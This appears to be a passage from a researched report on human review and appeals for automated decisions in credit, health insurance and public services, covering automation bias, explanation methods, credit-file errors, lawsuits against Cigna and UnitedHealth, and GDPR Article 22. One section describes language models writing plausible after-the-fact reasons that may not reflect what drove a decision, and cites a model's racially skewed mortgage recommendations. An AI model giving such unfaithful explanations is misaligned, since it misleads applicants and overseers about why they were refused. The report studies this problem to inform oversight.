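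In a hypothetical example, an underwriter believes that borrowers in group B are 8 percentage points more likely to default than otherwise similar borrowers in group A. The true difference is 2 points. A model that ignores group membership estimates a 10% default risk for both. Because that estimate contains no information about the difference between the groups, she applies her own belief and adjusts the figures to 6% for A and 14% for B. A model that included group membership would estimate 9% for A and 11% for B. If she trusted it, the gap between her estimates would shrink from 8 points to about 2.

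The blind model would produce the smaller gap if the lender used the predictions automatically, but the model that includes group membership can do so when a biased underwriter uses them. Gillis and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a decision-maker who starts with exaggerated beliefs about a group and updates them rationally as data comes in.

In another experiment, 1,241 people guessed how well others had done on a maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with the average score of similar people. These averages either combined men and women or covered only the test-taker's own gender. Women had done better than men on the test. Participants who saw combined averages guessed that women had done worse, while those who saw separate averages rated men and women about equally.

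These results are preliminary, and prejudice against women does not seem to explain them. When Gillis and colleagues compared men and women with the same mix of ages and education, participants who saw combined averages rated the men and women about equally. Participants seem to have made the mistake because they misjudged how education relates to maths scores among women. Separate averages also widened the difference between otherwise similar men and women, in women's favour.

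A lender in the United States could not simply adopt the remedy, because fair lending law bars it from using gender to assess credit risk. But it can test its final decisions for bias as well as its model. If underwriters can adjust the model's output, finding no bias in the model is weak evidence that the final decisions are unbiased.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Reviewers can trust a machine too much or too little. Too much trust, or automation bias, lowers c because reviewers let mistakes through. Reviewers with algorithm aversion reject a machine's output even where it is better than their own judgment, which raises s because they replace good decisions with worse ones. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals they studied as showing algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

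Medicine provides some of the clearest evidence of automation bias. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, gives several examples. In one study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

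Explanations do not reliably help reviewers catch mistakes, and a clear explanation can make a bad recommendation more convincing. In another study that the EDPS cites, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. They chose less accurately when they received a wrong recommendation with an easily understood explanation.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, compared evidence of this kind with what policymakers expect of reviewers. Green found 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world on human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stressed that staff must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

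Green argues that all three approaches have weaknesses. An agency can avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by having someone approve each output. Discretion does not help if people use it badly. The third group of documents rejects rubber-stamping, but none of the documents gives a standard for deciding when human involvement is meaningful. They suggest that reviewers should be able to override the system, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. But overrides often make decisions worse, explanations can increase misplaced trust, and automation bias persists even after training.

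In policing and the courts, human reviewers sometimes trust the machine too much and sometimes override it unfairly. London officers who used live facial recognition believed its matches were correct about three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from algorithmic advice, mainly by detaining people whom the system recommended releasing. Several studies also found that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

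Reviewers miss mistakes partly because the job is hard. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check the machine. Judging whether a model's risk estimate is right can be harder than making an estimate, especially if the reviewer cannot see how the model reached it.

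Green's second objection is that weak review can make a bad system seem safe. It can also shift the blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, although the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Before agencies adopt a system, Green would instead make them justify it and produce evidence that any planned human review works.

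This is a strong case against assuming that review works, but it does not show that review always fails. Much of the evidence comes from laboratory tasks and criminal justice, where reviewers' goals may differ from those of the model's designers. A judge who detains someone despite a low risk score may care more about avoiding a serious crime. Green also acknowledges that staff at one American child-welfare agency overrode many of a system's errors.

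### Experienced staff at work

The child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a risk score to help staff decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reviews two studies of its staff. One found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score misestimated the risk, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. The other found that staff judgment narrowed the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went forward, from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%.

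But experience does not always make overrides fairer. Lee and colleagues also describe a bail reform in Kentucky that gave judges a recommended decision based on a risk score. Judges overrode it to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

Lee and colleagues ran their own experiment in the admissions office of a selective American university. They built two similarly accurate models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission on a scale from 1 to 10. The models gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers chose at random which score the admissions officers would see.

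If officers had simply followed the score, applicants would have done better when officers saw the higher of their two scores. The difference was only 0.42 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The officers could read essays and recommendation letters, and the university used the score only to help them decide where to focus.

The result rules out heavy reliance on the score, but perhaps not a modest influence. The margin of error allows for an increase of about 1.1 points, and only about 4% of the applicants with differing scores got in. The experiment also measures influence rather than accuracy, so an officer who ignored every score would pass this test without catching any mistakes.

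Recruiters in Denmark made a biased system's results more equal between women and men. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) examined 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal. An AI system recommended candidates for each vacancy, and recruiters could consult or ignore the list before searching for candidates themselves. For both the recruiters' contacts and the system's recommendations, Kaya and Bogers divided the share of available women selected by the share of available men selected, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates.

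The system's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.70. Recruiters who ignored them reached 0.81, and those who looked at them first reached 0.85. The improvement came mostly from the extra searching these recruiters did beyond approving or rejecting the machine's suggestions. The ratio was 0.79 among candidates they took from the recommended list and 0.88 among those they then found themselves.

Recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on how hard a vacancy was to fill or its industry, so the vacancies in the two groups may have differed in ways that affected the ratios. A ratio closer to 1 means that recruiters contacted men and women at more similar rates. It doesn't show whether they found better candidates.

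### Loan applications that do not fit the form

The best case for human review in consumer lending comes from applications that the software cannot represent properly. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) examines German consumer loans of up to about €1 million. It draws on a discussion with 13 experts and interviews with 19, including bank staff, debt advisers, regulators and people from the credit agency Schufa.

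One bank adviser described a couple who wanted a loan shortly before retirement. The man had accepted a severance payment that easily covered the ten months until his pension began, but the system recorded that he had no income. An employee could see that the couple would have enough money.

The employee only needs to notice that the data gives a false picture and supply what is missing, which does not require predicting defaults better than the model. For mistakes of this kind, c may be high and s low, as with correcting a credit file. This fits the evidence from business lending, where human discretion helped most with customers the model had little information about.

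The same freedom lets staff turn away good applicants. One adviser said colleagues in the credit department sometimes refused a business customer because another firm in the same industry had once defaulted. A financial researcher described a lender that would reject a consumer loan if an employee had a bad feeling about it, even when everything else looked good.

Some employees also mistook the software for AI, while managers explained that it followed fixed rules. An employee who overestimates a system may be reluctant to question it.

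The interviews show that staff can save unusual applications from rejection, but not how often they do so or how those loans turn out. The banks' employees also have an interest in describing their judgment as valuable. Several interviewees worried that online forms leave applicants responsible for making their own circumstances fit.

### Review on paper and no review at all

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), customers suing the American health insurer Cigna allege that its doctors used its PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") software to deny thousands of claims in bulk without meaningful medical review. According to Hilton, in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the customers put the total in the hundreds of thousands and argue that California law required that each claim be examined individually.

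In its formal reply, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on these customers' claims broke federal law on benefit plans. If doctors signed batches of denials without looking at them, they could not have caught any mistakes, whether or not PxDx counts as an algorithm.

Reviewing 200,000 claims at two minutes each would take one doctor about 6,700 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. Regulators could similarly compare the number of decisions any firm's staff signed with the hours they spent on them.

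The courts have not settled the dispute. The lawsuit began in July 2023, and the *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) named six plaintiffs. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that in March 2025 a federal judge dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for denied benefits because they had not alleged enough facts, but allowed the case to continue. The judge also dismissed other federal and state claims by three of the six. The *Joint Stipulation*, filed in August 2026, names only two plaintiffs. Both sides were still gathering evidence and asked for more time, and they had not finished arguing over whether the case could cover other customers.

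About 85% of the fraud findings that Michigan's MiDAS system made without human review were wrong, resulting in roughly 34,000 false accusations. Findings that involved staff were wrong 44% of the time. At that rate, the same number of cases would have resulted in about 17,700 false accusations, roughly half as many, though staff may have handled different kinds of cases.

When so many findings are wrong, almost any review helps. Even reversing findings at random would have corrected more mistakes than it added. So many errors are a reason to stop using the system rather than hire reviewers for it, and an error rate of 44% is still far too high for accusations of fraud.

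### What a reviewer needs

Drawing on research by Sterz and colleagues, the EDPS sets out four conditions for effective oversight:

- Control. The system must give reviewers a practical way to change or stop its decision.
- Information. They must be able to see what they need to judge the decision.
- Authority. They must be free to override the system when this is appropriate.
- Suitable intentions. They must want to prevent harm and treat people fairly, and their employer must not reward them for doing something else.

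Giving reviewers the authority to overrule a machine does not ensure that they catch its mistakes. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were responsible for checking automated demands for repayment of welfare benefits. Managers set targets for how many notices staff issued, and many employees sent them without checking them properly.

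Time is just as important, and easier to measure. In 2026, the EDPS published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* for EU institutions to assess themselves. The checklist includes a maximum workload for each shift and no other duties during review. Reviewers should also be able to halt the whole system if they suspect a wider fault, without fear of punishment. For decisions with serious effects, the checklist recommends that more than one reviewer assess the case independently.

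Training should include examples of the system's failures, because research that the EDPS cites found that seeing them can reduce automation bias. Reviewers can also record their own judgment before they see the machine's output, which makes it harder to agree out of habit. Green also considers this promising, although it takes longer and may lead some reviewers to defend their first answer.

The professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment pointed out that reviewers also need to learn how their decisions turned out. The EU Policy Lab's summary of the experiment, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. In lending, this feedback covers only approved loans, so on its own it may make an underwriter too strict.

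The override rate is a poor guide to whether review is working, though firms often use it that way. An outside audit of Viogén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations 95% of the time. They could have been trusting it blindly, or the system could have been accurate. Under some official guidance, very frequent agreement is a sign that a decision is really automated, while under the EDPS checklist, a need for frequent intervention is a sign that the system isn't ready for use.

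Neither a high nor a low override rate shows that review reduces mistakes. In the earlier example, the reviewer of 1,000 cases overrode 85 decisions and left more mistakes than the machine had made. A reviewer who corrected 30 mistakes and reversed 5 correct decisions would override only 35, but would cut the number of mistakes from 100 to 75.

A firm can plant test cases to find out which kind of reviewer it has. Airport security services already do this by adding fictional threats to X-ray images and telling screeners afterwards what they missed. The EDPS checklist recommends similar tests, with a record of how accurately and quickly reviewers respond. A lender could add someone else's debt to some copies of old credit files, leave other copies unchanged, and count how many of each its reviewers judge correctly. This would estimate both c and s for mistakes of fact, but not for mistakes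 of prediction, because nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

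## Can a consumer understand and overturn a wrong decision?

A human reviewer can spot a stranger's debt in an applicant's credit file, but only if the case reaches a reviewer. After an automated refusal, the applicant usually has to suspect a mistake, find it and persuade somebody to correct it, and may give up at any of these steps.

### From a refusal to a reason

The woman who applied for a $10,000 loan had a 10% default risk, and the lender approved applicants whose risk was below about 14%. Suppose a credit-reporting agency has added a stranger's unpaid debt to her file, and the lender refuses her.

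A consumer who is wrongly refused a loan knows that she did not get it, but she may not know that a model made the decision. If the same mistake only raised her interest rate, she might not suspect anything. American law generally requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, and European law gives people some right to an explanation of automated decisions, but these rights help only if organisations respect them. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites reports of American state agencies that used algorithms without telling people that a decision had been made, explaining it adequately or giving enough information about how to appeal.

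Private firms can be just as hard to challenge. Lyons and colleagues also describe a survey of 519 social media users about the removal of their posts. Some platforms offered no review. Many of the 230 users who appealed had trouble doing so, often because they couldn't find instructions, and some never received an answer. A person refused a loan can run into the same obstacles and has more at stake.

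### Three explanations of one refusal

Suppose the lender's model is:

ln(chance of repayment ÷ chance of default) = 3.0 − 2.0 × (share of credit limits used) − 0.9 × (debts in collection) + 0.1 × (years in job)

The woman uses 60% of her credit limits and has held her job for four years. With the stranger's debt in her file, her score is 3.0 − 1.2 − 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3, which means a default risk of about 21%. The lender requires a score of at least 1.83. Without the debt, she would score 2.2 and get the loan.

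One kind of explanation lists the main factors behind an applicant's score. To work out how much each factor lowered the score, the lender has to compare the applicant with someone else. This could be the average approved borrower, who might use 20% of their credit limits, have no debts in collection and have held a job for six years. It could also be the average applicant, who might use 30%, have 0.5 debts in collection and have held a job for five years.

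| | Effect compared with average approved borrower | Effect compared with average applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Uses 60% of credit limits | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| One debt in collection | −0.9 | −0.45 |
| Four years in job | −0.2 | −0.1 |

Both columns are correct. Each adds up to the difference between her score and the score of the person she is compared with. But the debt is the main factor in the first column, and her card balances are the main factor in the second. If the lender reports only the main factor, the first comparison leads her to the mistake, while the second leads her to think she should pay off her cards.

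Another kind of explanation gives the smallest change that would have led to approval. She would have got the loan if she had used 33% of her credit limits instead of 60%. With limits totalling $10,000, she would have to pay off $2,700. Researchers call a list of such changes a "flipset" because each one would flip the model's decision. Such a list gives her a target, although the lender may change its model or cut-off before she reaches it.

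There may be several such changes, and which one is smallest depends on how the lender measures them. Removing the debt would also have been enough. Software that looks for changes an applicant can make might omit this option, since people cannot normally erase a past debt, and the woman could then spend $2,700 to make up for a debt she never owed. As Lyons and colleagues explain, such advice assumes that the decision was correct. If the data are wrong, the applicant needs an appeal instead.

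The lender could also explain the model's general logic, in this case by publishing the formula and the cut-off. The applicant could then check the calculation, and a consumer group could ask why years in a job should count at all. A list of the data the lender uses would not be enough. Sweden's data protection authority fined the payments company Klarna in 2022 for failures of this kind (Mike, 2026, *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*). Klarna's privacy notice named types of data, such as contact and financial information, but did not explain which circumstances would always lead to a refusal.

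Many machine learning models can't be reduced to a short formula, so firms use software to approximate how the model treated one applicant. One method, LIME, makes slightly altered copies of the application, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results. Another, SHAP, takes the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline and assigns part of it to each fact in the file. The two methods can rank the same facts differently because they measure slightly different things.

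Mike cites several critics of these methods. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim warn that partial explanations may omit important logic or be too abstract for ordinary people. Cynthia Rudin argues that firms should use models people can understand directly, instead of black-box models, for high-stakes decisions. A simple model would not settle which comparison to use, as the loan example shows, but anyone could check its arithmetic.

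None of these explanations can show that the debt belongs to someone else. Only the woman knows she never borrowed the money, so she needs to see the data as well as the reasons. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned in 2017 of a "transparency fallacy", in which people appear to have a remedy but get no real protection.

### Reasons written by a language model

A language model could write the woman a fluent letter about her card balances, but the reasons it gives may not match the calculations that led it to recommend a refusal. These models produce text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. If someone asks for reasons after the recommendation, the model writes something that plausibly follows from the refusal and the file, without consulting a record of those calculations.

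Asking the model to reason before it decides can help, because the decision may then depend on the reasoning it wrote. But that reasoning can still leave out something that influenced the result. In the mortgage experiment by Bowen and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo recommended approving Black applicants less often than otherwise identical white applicants. A letter explaining one of those refusals could have truthfully mentioned only the applicant's debts and credit score, and the applicant would not have known that race affected the outcome.

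A lender could test a model's stated reasons by changing one fact at a time. If the stated reason is high card balances, the lender can lower them and see whether the recommendation changes, then restore them and change only the applicant's name. An applicant usually has no access to the system and cannot do this.

### Finding and disputing an error in a credit file

The best-known estimate of credit file errors comes from a 2013 Federal Trade Commission study. It found that one in five consumers had a verified error in a credit report and one in twenty had a serious one, according to the National Consumer Law Center (2026), an American advocacy group. If those rates still held, a lender with 10,000 applicants could expect about 500 of them to have a serious error in their credit reports.

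More recent figures come from people who volunteered to check their credit reports. In testimony to Congress, Ejaz (2021) reported that 34% of participants in a Consumer Reports project found at least one error. Most of them found a wrong name, address or other personal detail, and 11% of all participants found wrong account information, which is more likely to affect a score. In a later project by Consumer Reports and WorkMoney, almost half of the volunteers found errors, according to Kiplinger's *The Hidden Credit Report Crisis That Could Cost You Thousands*. People who already suspect a problem are more likely to volunteer, so these figures probably overstate how common errors are.

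The agency might not correct an error even after a consumer finds it. Ejaz describes Victoria Ross, whose TransUnion report showed a PayPal balance of about $1,200 that she had already paid off. When she looked for a car loan, lenders offered her interest rates she could not afford. She filed several disputes, but TransUnion corrected the report only after Consumer Reports contacted the company.

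Consumers who cannot resolve a dispute with a credit-reporting agency can complain to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator. It received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, about twice as many as in 2024, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026). About 5.8 million of them, or 88%, concerned credit or consumer reports. The CFPB generally forwards a complaint to the company and asks for a response, so the company still decides whether to change the record.

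The chance of getting a correction this way seems to have fallen. ProPublica analysed the complaint data and found that TransUnion's relief rate, the share of complaints it resolved in the customer's favour, began to drop sharply in summer 2025. By October it was about half its earlier level. Experian was hardly granting any relief, according to a summary by Sichelman. Equifax's rate did not show a similar decline, probably because the company had agreed with the CFPB to fix deficiencies.

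The CFPB gives a more favourable account, in which the three agencies closed more than 1.3 million complaints in 2024 and at least 2 million in 2025 by changing a record or giving other non-monetary relief. Both accounts can be right, because the number of corrections can rise while the share of successful complaints falls. The CFPB also argues that many complaints are not genuine, and blames bots, credit repair firms and businesses that try to raise customers' scores by disputing accurate information. PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* reports that the CFPB also mentioned AI tools that act for consumers.

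A falling relief rate could mean that the agencies are ignoring more valid complaints or receiving more invalid ones. Two agencies cut their rates sharply while the one under a legal agreement did not, which suggests that invalid complaints are not the whole explanation. To find out how many rejected complaints were valid, someone would have to check the underlying records for a random sample of them.

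Even a successful dispute changes only the file, so the woman must then ask the lender to reconsider or apply again. By then she may have lost whatever she wanted the loan for. If the lender refuses to reconsider, she may be able to go to an ombudsman, an independent official or body that settles complaints without a court case, but not every country or industry has one. Going to court costs money and takes time, and Lyons and colleagues note that many people don't know their legal rights.

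### How often patients appeal, and how often they win

American health insurance has better data on appeals than consumer credit does. Insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, by the health policy research organisation KFF, covers private plans in Medicare, the public programme that mainly serves Americans aged 65 and over. KFF found that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of denials, and that insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

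KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives the newest figures, which are for 2025. They also cover Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and the Marketplace, where people buy their own insurance under the Affordable Care Act. The insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received.

| Type of denial | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
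|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorisation, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorisation, 2025 | Not published | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, prior authorisation, 2025 | Not published | 47% |
| Marketplace, prior authorisation, 2025 | Not published | 43% |
| Marketplace, claims after treatment, 2024 | Under 1% | About a third |

The lower Medicare Advantage figure for 2025 covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, so it does not show that appeals became less successful. Success rates also varied widely among these insurers. Centene reversed more than 90% of the denials patients appealed, while Kaiser Permanente reversed 40%.

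Automatic independent review may explain some of the difference between programmes. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The other two programmes don't do this automatically. According to KFF, the health department's inspector general has suggested that insurers may look more carefully at a first appeal if they know an outsider will check the result.

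The last row of the table comes from KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). Insurers denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks, and patients appealed at least 262,982 of them. At least 5,881 claims went on to an external reviewer. That is about 3,100 appeals and 70 external reviews per million denied claims.

Some people who didn't appeal lacked a good case. A quarter of the recorded reasons for denial were administrative, such as duplicate claims or missing information, and only 5% concerned medical necessity. But many people also don't know their options. In a 2023 survey, only 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. The share was 58% among people with Medicare and 34% among those with Marketplace plans.

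### Why successful appeals do not reveal the error rate

Patients and doctors are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the 80.7% success rate for appeals can't be used as the share of all denials that were wrong.

Suppose a share a of denials are appealed and a share w of those appeals succeed. Assume for simplicity that appeals always reach the right answer. The error rate among all denials is then at least aw, if every unappealed denial was right, and at most aw + (1 − a), if every one was wrong. In Medicare Advantage in 2024, 11.5% of denials were appealed and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded, so the error rate could be anywhere from about 9% to about 98%.

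A random sample can narrow this range. In *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, the US health department's inspector general examined 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Experts reviewed the case files, and doctors examined some of the medical records. The inspector general estimated that 13% of denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules.

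In the same year, patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of denials, and their success rate was similar to the 83% recorded in 2022, according to KFF. About 13 of every 100 denials were wrong, but only about six were reversed on appeal. Even if all six reversals corrected real mistakes, about seven wrongful denials remained. The success rate covers only appealed denials and was far higher than the error rate of about 13% among all denials.

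The comparison is rough because the two sources cover different insurers and periods. Appeals can also succeed because a doctor sends in a missing document, in which case the original denial may have been reasonable. But insurers sometimes asked for documents they did not need. The inspector general found cases in which the existing records already supported the treatment, and others in which insurers had added their own requirements, such as an X-ray before a more advanced scan.

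The inspector general also examined denials of payment and found that 18% of the denied requests had met the relevant rules. Most of these mistakes happened because staff overlooked something, such as a document, or because systems were programmed or updated incorrectly.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The same confusion about error rates appears in coverage of a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer. The case concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. According to Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*, the tool compares the patient with a database of 6 million others and predicts a discharge date. Customers sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used these predictions to decide when to stop paying.

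One of the patients was Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The insurer stopped paying for his nursing-home care after two and a half weeks of physiotherapy, although his therapist had noted that his muscles were still weak. It rejected his appeal. Lokken stayed in the home, at a cost of around $150,000, until he died about a year later, according to the complaint. The complaint also alleges that staff could not show nH Predict's reports to patients or doctors who asked about extending care, which would mean the family had to dispute a prediction they could not see.

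UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In a statement, its subsidiary Optum described nH Predict as a guide to the care a patient may need (Thubron, *UnitedHealthcare accused of using AI that denies critical medical care coverage*). In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that Lokken's side appealed and that the company did not cover his later care, but denies most of the other allegations.

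Many reports about the case give nH Predict a "90% error rate". HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* explains that this figure is the alleged share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If 0.2% of denials led to an appeal, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to almost 100%. The newsletter, which is critical of insurers, also reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the length the tool predicted. Such a target would be better evidence that the predictions influenced decisions, but it wouldn't show how often they were wrong.

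The evidence is firmer on naviHealth's decisions about who could enter a nursing facility. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* examined requests to 19 insurers in June 2024. Patients and doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and insurers reversed 95% of those, so at least 17% of all denials were overturned. NaviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14% of them, while insurers denied 11% of the requests they handled themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that were appealed.

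These figures raise serious doubts about the insurers' first decisions, but they do not test nH Predict, because they concern admission to a facility and the lawsuit is about how long the insurer keeps paying. Connole reports that AHIP, the insurers' trade association, objected that the inspector general had ignored wide variation in the cost and quality of this kind of care. Such variation might justify scrutiny of the requests, but it does not explain why insurers reversed nearly every denial that patients challenged.

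UnitedHealth told customers in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims, and the court has allowed the lawsuit to proceed only on whether the company broke that promise. *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) requires UnitedHealth to disclose how nH Predict works, whether its developers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and what savings the company expected from buying naviHealth. UnitedHealth must also hand over documents about its internal AI Review Board's oversight of the tool.

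UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the tool's data, rules or source code, or the medical guidelines behind it, because the surviving claim is about whether the company broke a promise that doctors would decide. It could have broken that promise even if the tool was accurate. The customers may therefore learn whether the tool took over from doctors without being able to check whether its prediction for Lokken was reasonable.

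By September 2026 the court had not decided whether the case could cover other customers. In May, its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the customers until 31 December to ask for this and set an approximate trial-ready date of December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because the *Scheduling Order* (2026) extended one deadline in September and told both sides to propose new dates for others. Even on the May timetable, a trial would begin more than five years after Lokken's injury.

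### Appeal as a substitute for prior review

The strongest argument for relying on appeals is that they direct reviewers to disputed cases, which usually contain a larger share of mistakes. The insurance figures fit this. About 13% of denials in the 2019 sample were wrong, but insurers reversed more than 80% of the denials that patients appealed. An appeal can also bring in new information. A reviewer who read the woman's file before the refusal would probably have accepted the stranger's debt as hers.

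Appeals work best for people with time, confidence and someone to help them. Ross needed help from a national consumer organisation to get one balance corrected. A doctor will sometimes appeal for a patient, but a refused borrower usually acts alone. AI tools could make appeals easier to write, but they also make it easier to send thousands of baseless ones, which delays people with real complaints.

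A firm may also gain from mistakes that few people challenge. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 100 treatments that cost $10,000 each, and 12 patients appeal. If all 12 win, the insurer pays $120,000 and keeps $880,000. A lender has less to gain from wrongful refusals because it loses the profit on a good loan.

An appeal also comes after the decision, when some of the harm may be irreversible. A refund could repay Lokken's family $150,000, but it would not help a patient who left a nursing home early because he could not afford to stay. Such a patient would be better protected if the insurer kept paying until the appeal was over, though the insurer would sometimes pay for care it did not have to cover.

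Finally, appeals don't help people who never learn of a mistake. A borrower who pays a higher rate because of someone else's debt may think the price is normal. Nobody appeals a mistake in their favour either, so a firm that learns of its errors only through appeals will see only those that hurt consumers. The inspector general found wrongful denials by checking a sample, whether or not anyone had complained. To catch mistakes in a credit file, a lender could show applicants the main facts it holds about them before deciding. The woman could then point out that the debt is not hers without having to overturn a refusal.

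## What does European and British law require?

A lender gains little by showing applicants their data or hearing their objections, so consumers depend on the law to require both. The EU's main rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the law on personal data that has applied since 2018. Newer laws on consumer credit and AI overlap with it. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with a more permissive rule.

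### Which decisions Article 22 covers

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, identifies three conditions for this right to apply: there must be a decision about an individual, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect.

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a decision counts as "solely" automated unless someone with the authority and competence to change it considers all the relevant data. A lender whose staff sign refusals without opening the files is therefore still bound by Article 22.

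A Dutch court applied a similar test to Uber, which had deactivated the accounts of four drivers after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that the court found Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention in three of the four cases. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. The court looked to Uber for this evidence, which mattered because drivers cannot see how a company's review team works.

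The GDPR's introductory text, which helps courts interpret its articles, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect. The position on prices is less clear. The 2018 guidelines accept that a personalised price can have a significant effect if it is high enough to keep someone out of the market. An interest rate that is half a percentage point higher because of a stranger's debt may not meet that standard, even though the same mistake could cause a refusal.

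### The exceptions and the safeguards

A firm can make such decisions automatically in three situations: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists these situations in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*.

Lenders have most reason to use the contract exception, but it is hard to say what "necessary" means. Under the strict interpretation in the 2018 guidelines, automation is not necessary if a firm could achieve the same aim effectively in a way that intrudes less on people's privacy. Banks made loans for decades without automated decisions, so on the strictest reading lenders could almost never use this exception. But the guidelines also allow for firms that receive too many applications for people to handle, so an online lender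 with 500,000 requests for small loans a year has a better case than a local bank with 50 a week.

If a firm relies on a law instead, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Consent is harder for a lender to use than it looks, because the GDPR requires that people be free to refuse it. A lender that ignores everyone who withholds consent gives them little choice. To make the consent valid, it would probably have to offer a human decision as an alternative, which is the expense it wanted to avoid.

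A firm that relies on a contract or consent to make a solely automated decision must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. It can base such a decision on sensitive data, such as health records, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it must protect the person's rights in either case.

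Some rights apply whether a person or a machine made the decision. Anyone can ask a firm for a copy of their personal data and have inaccurate data corrected. The woman with a stranger's debt in her file could use both rights against a European credit agency even if a loan officer had made the decision.

### When a credit score is itself the decision

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay loans and sells the scores to lenders, but does not lend money itself. For years this division of work left a gap in the protection that Article 22 was supposed to give.

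A lender refused a loan to an applicant known in the court papers as OQ after SCHUFA supplied unfavourable information. OQ asked SCHUFA to give access to the data and delete some that was allegedly wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined how its method worked, but treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

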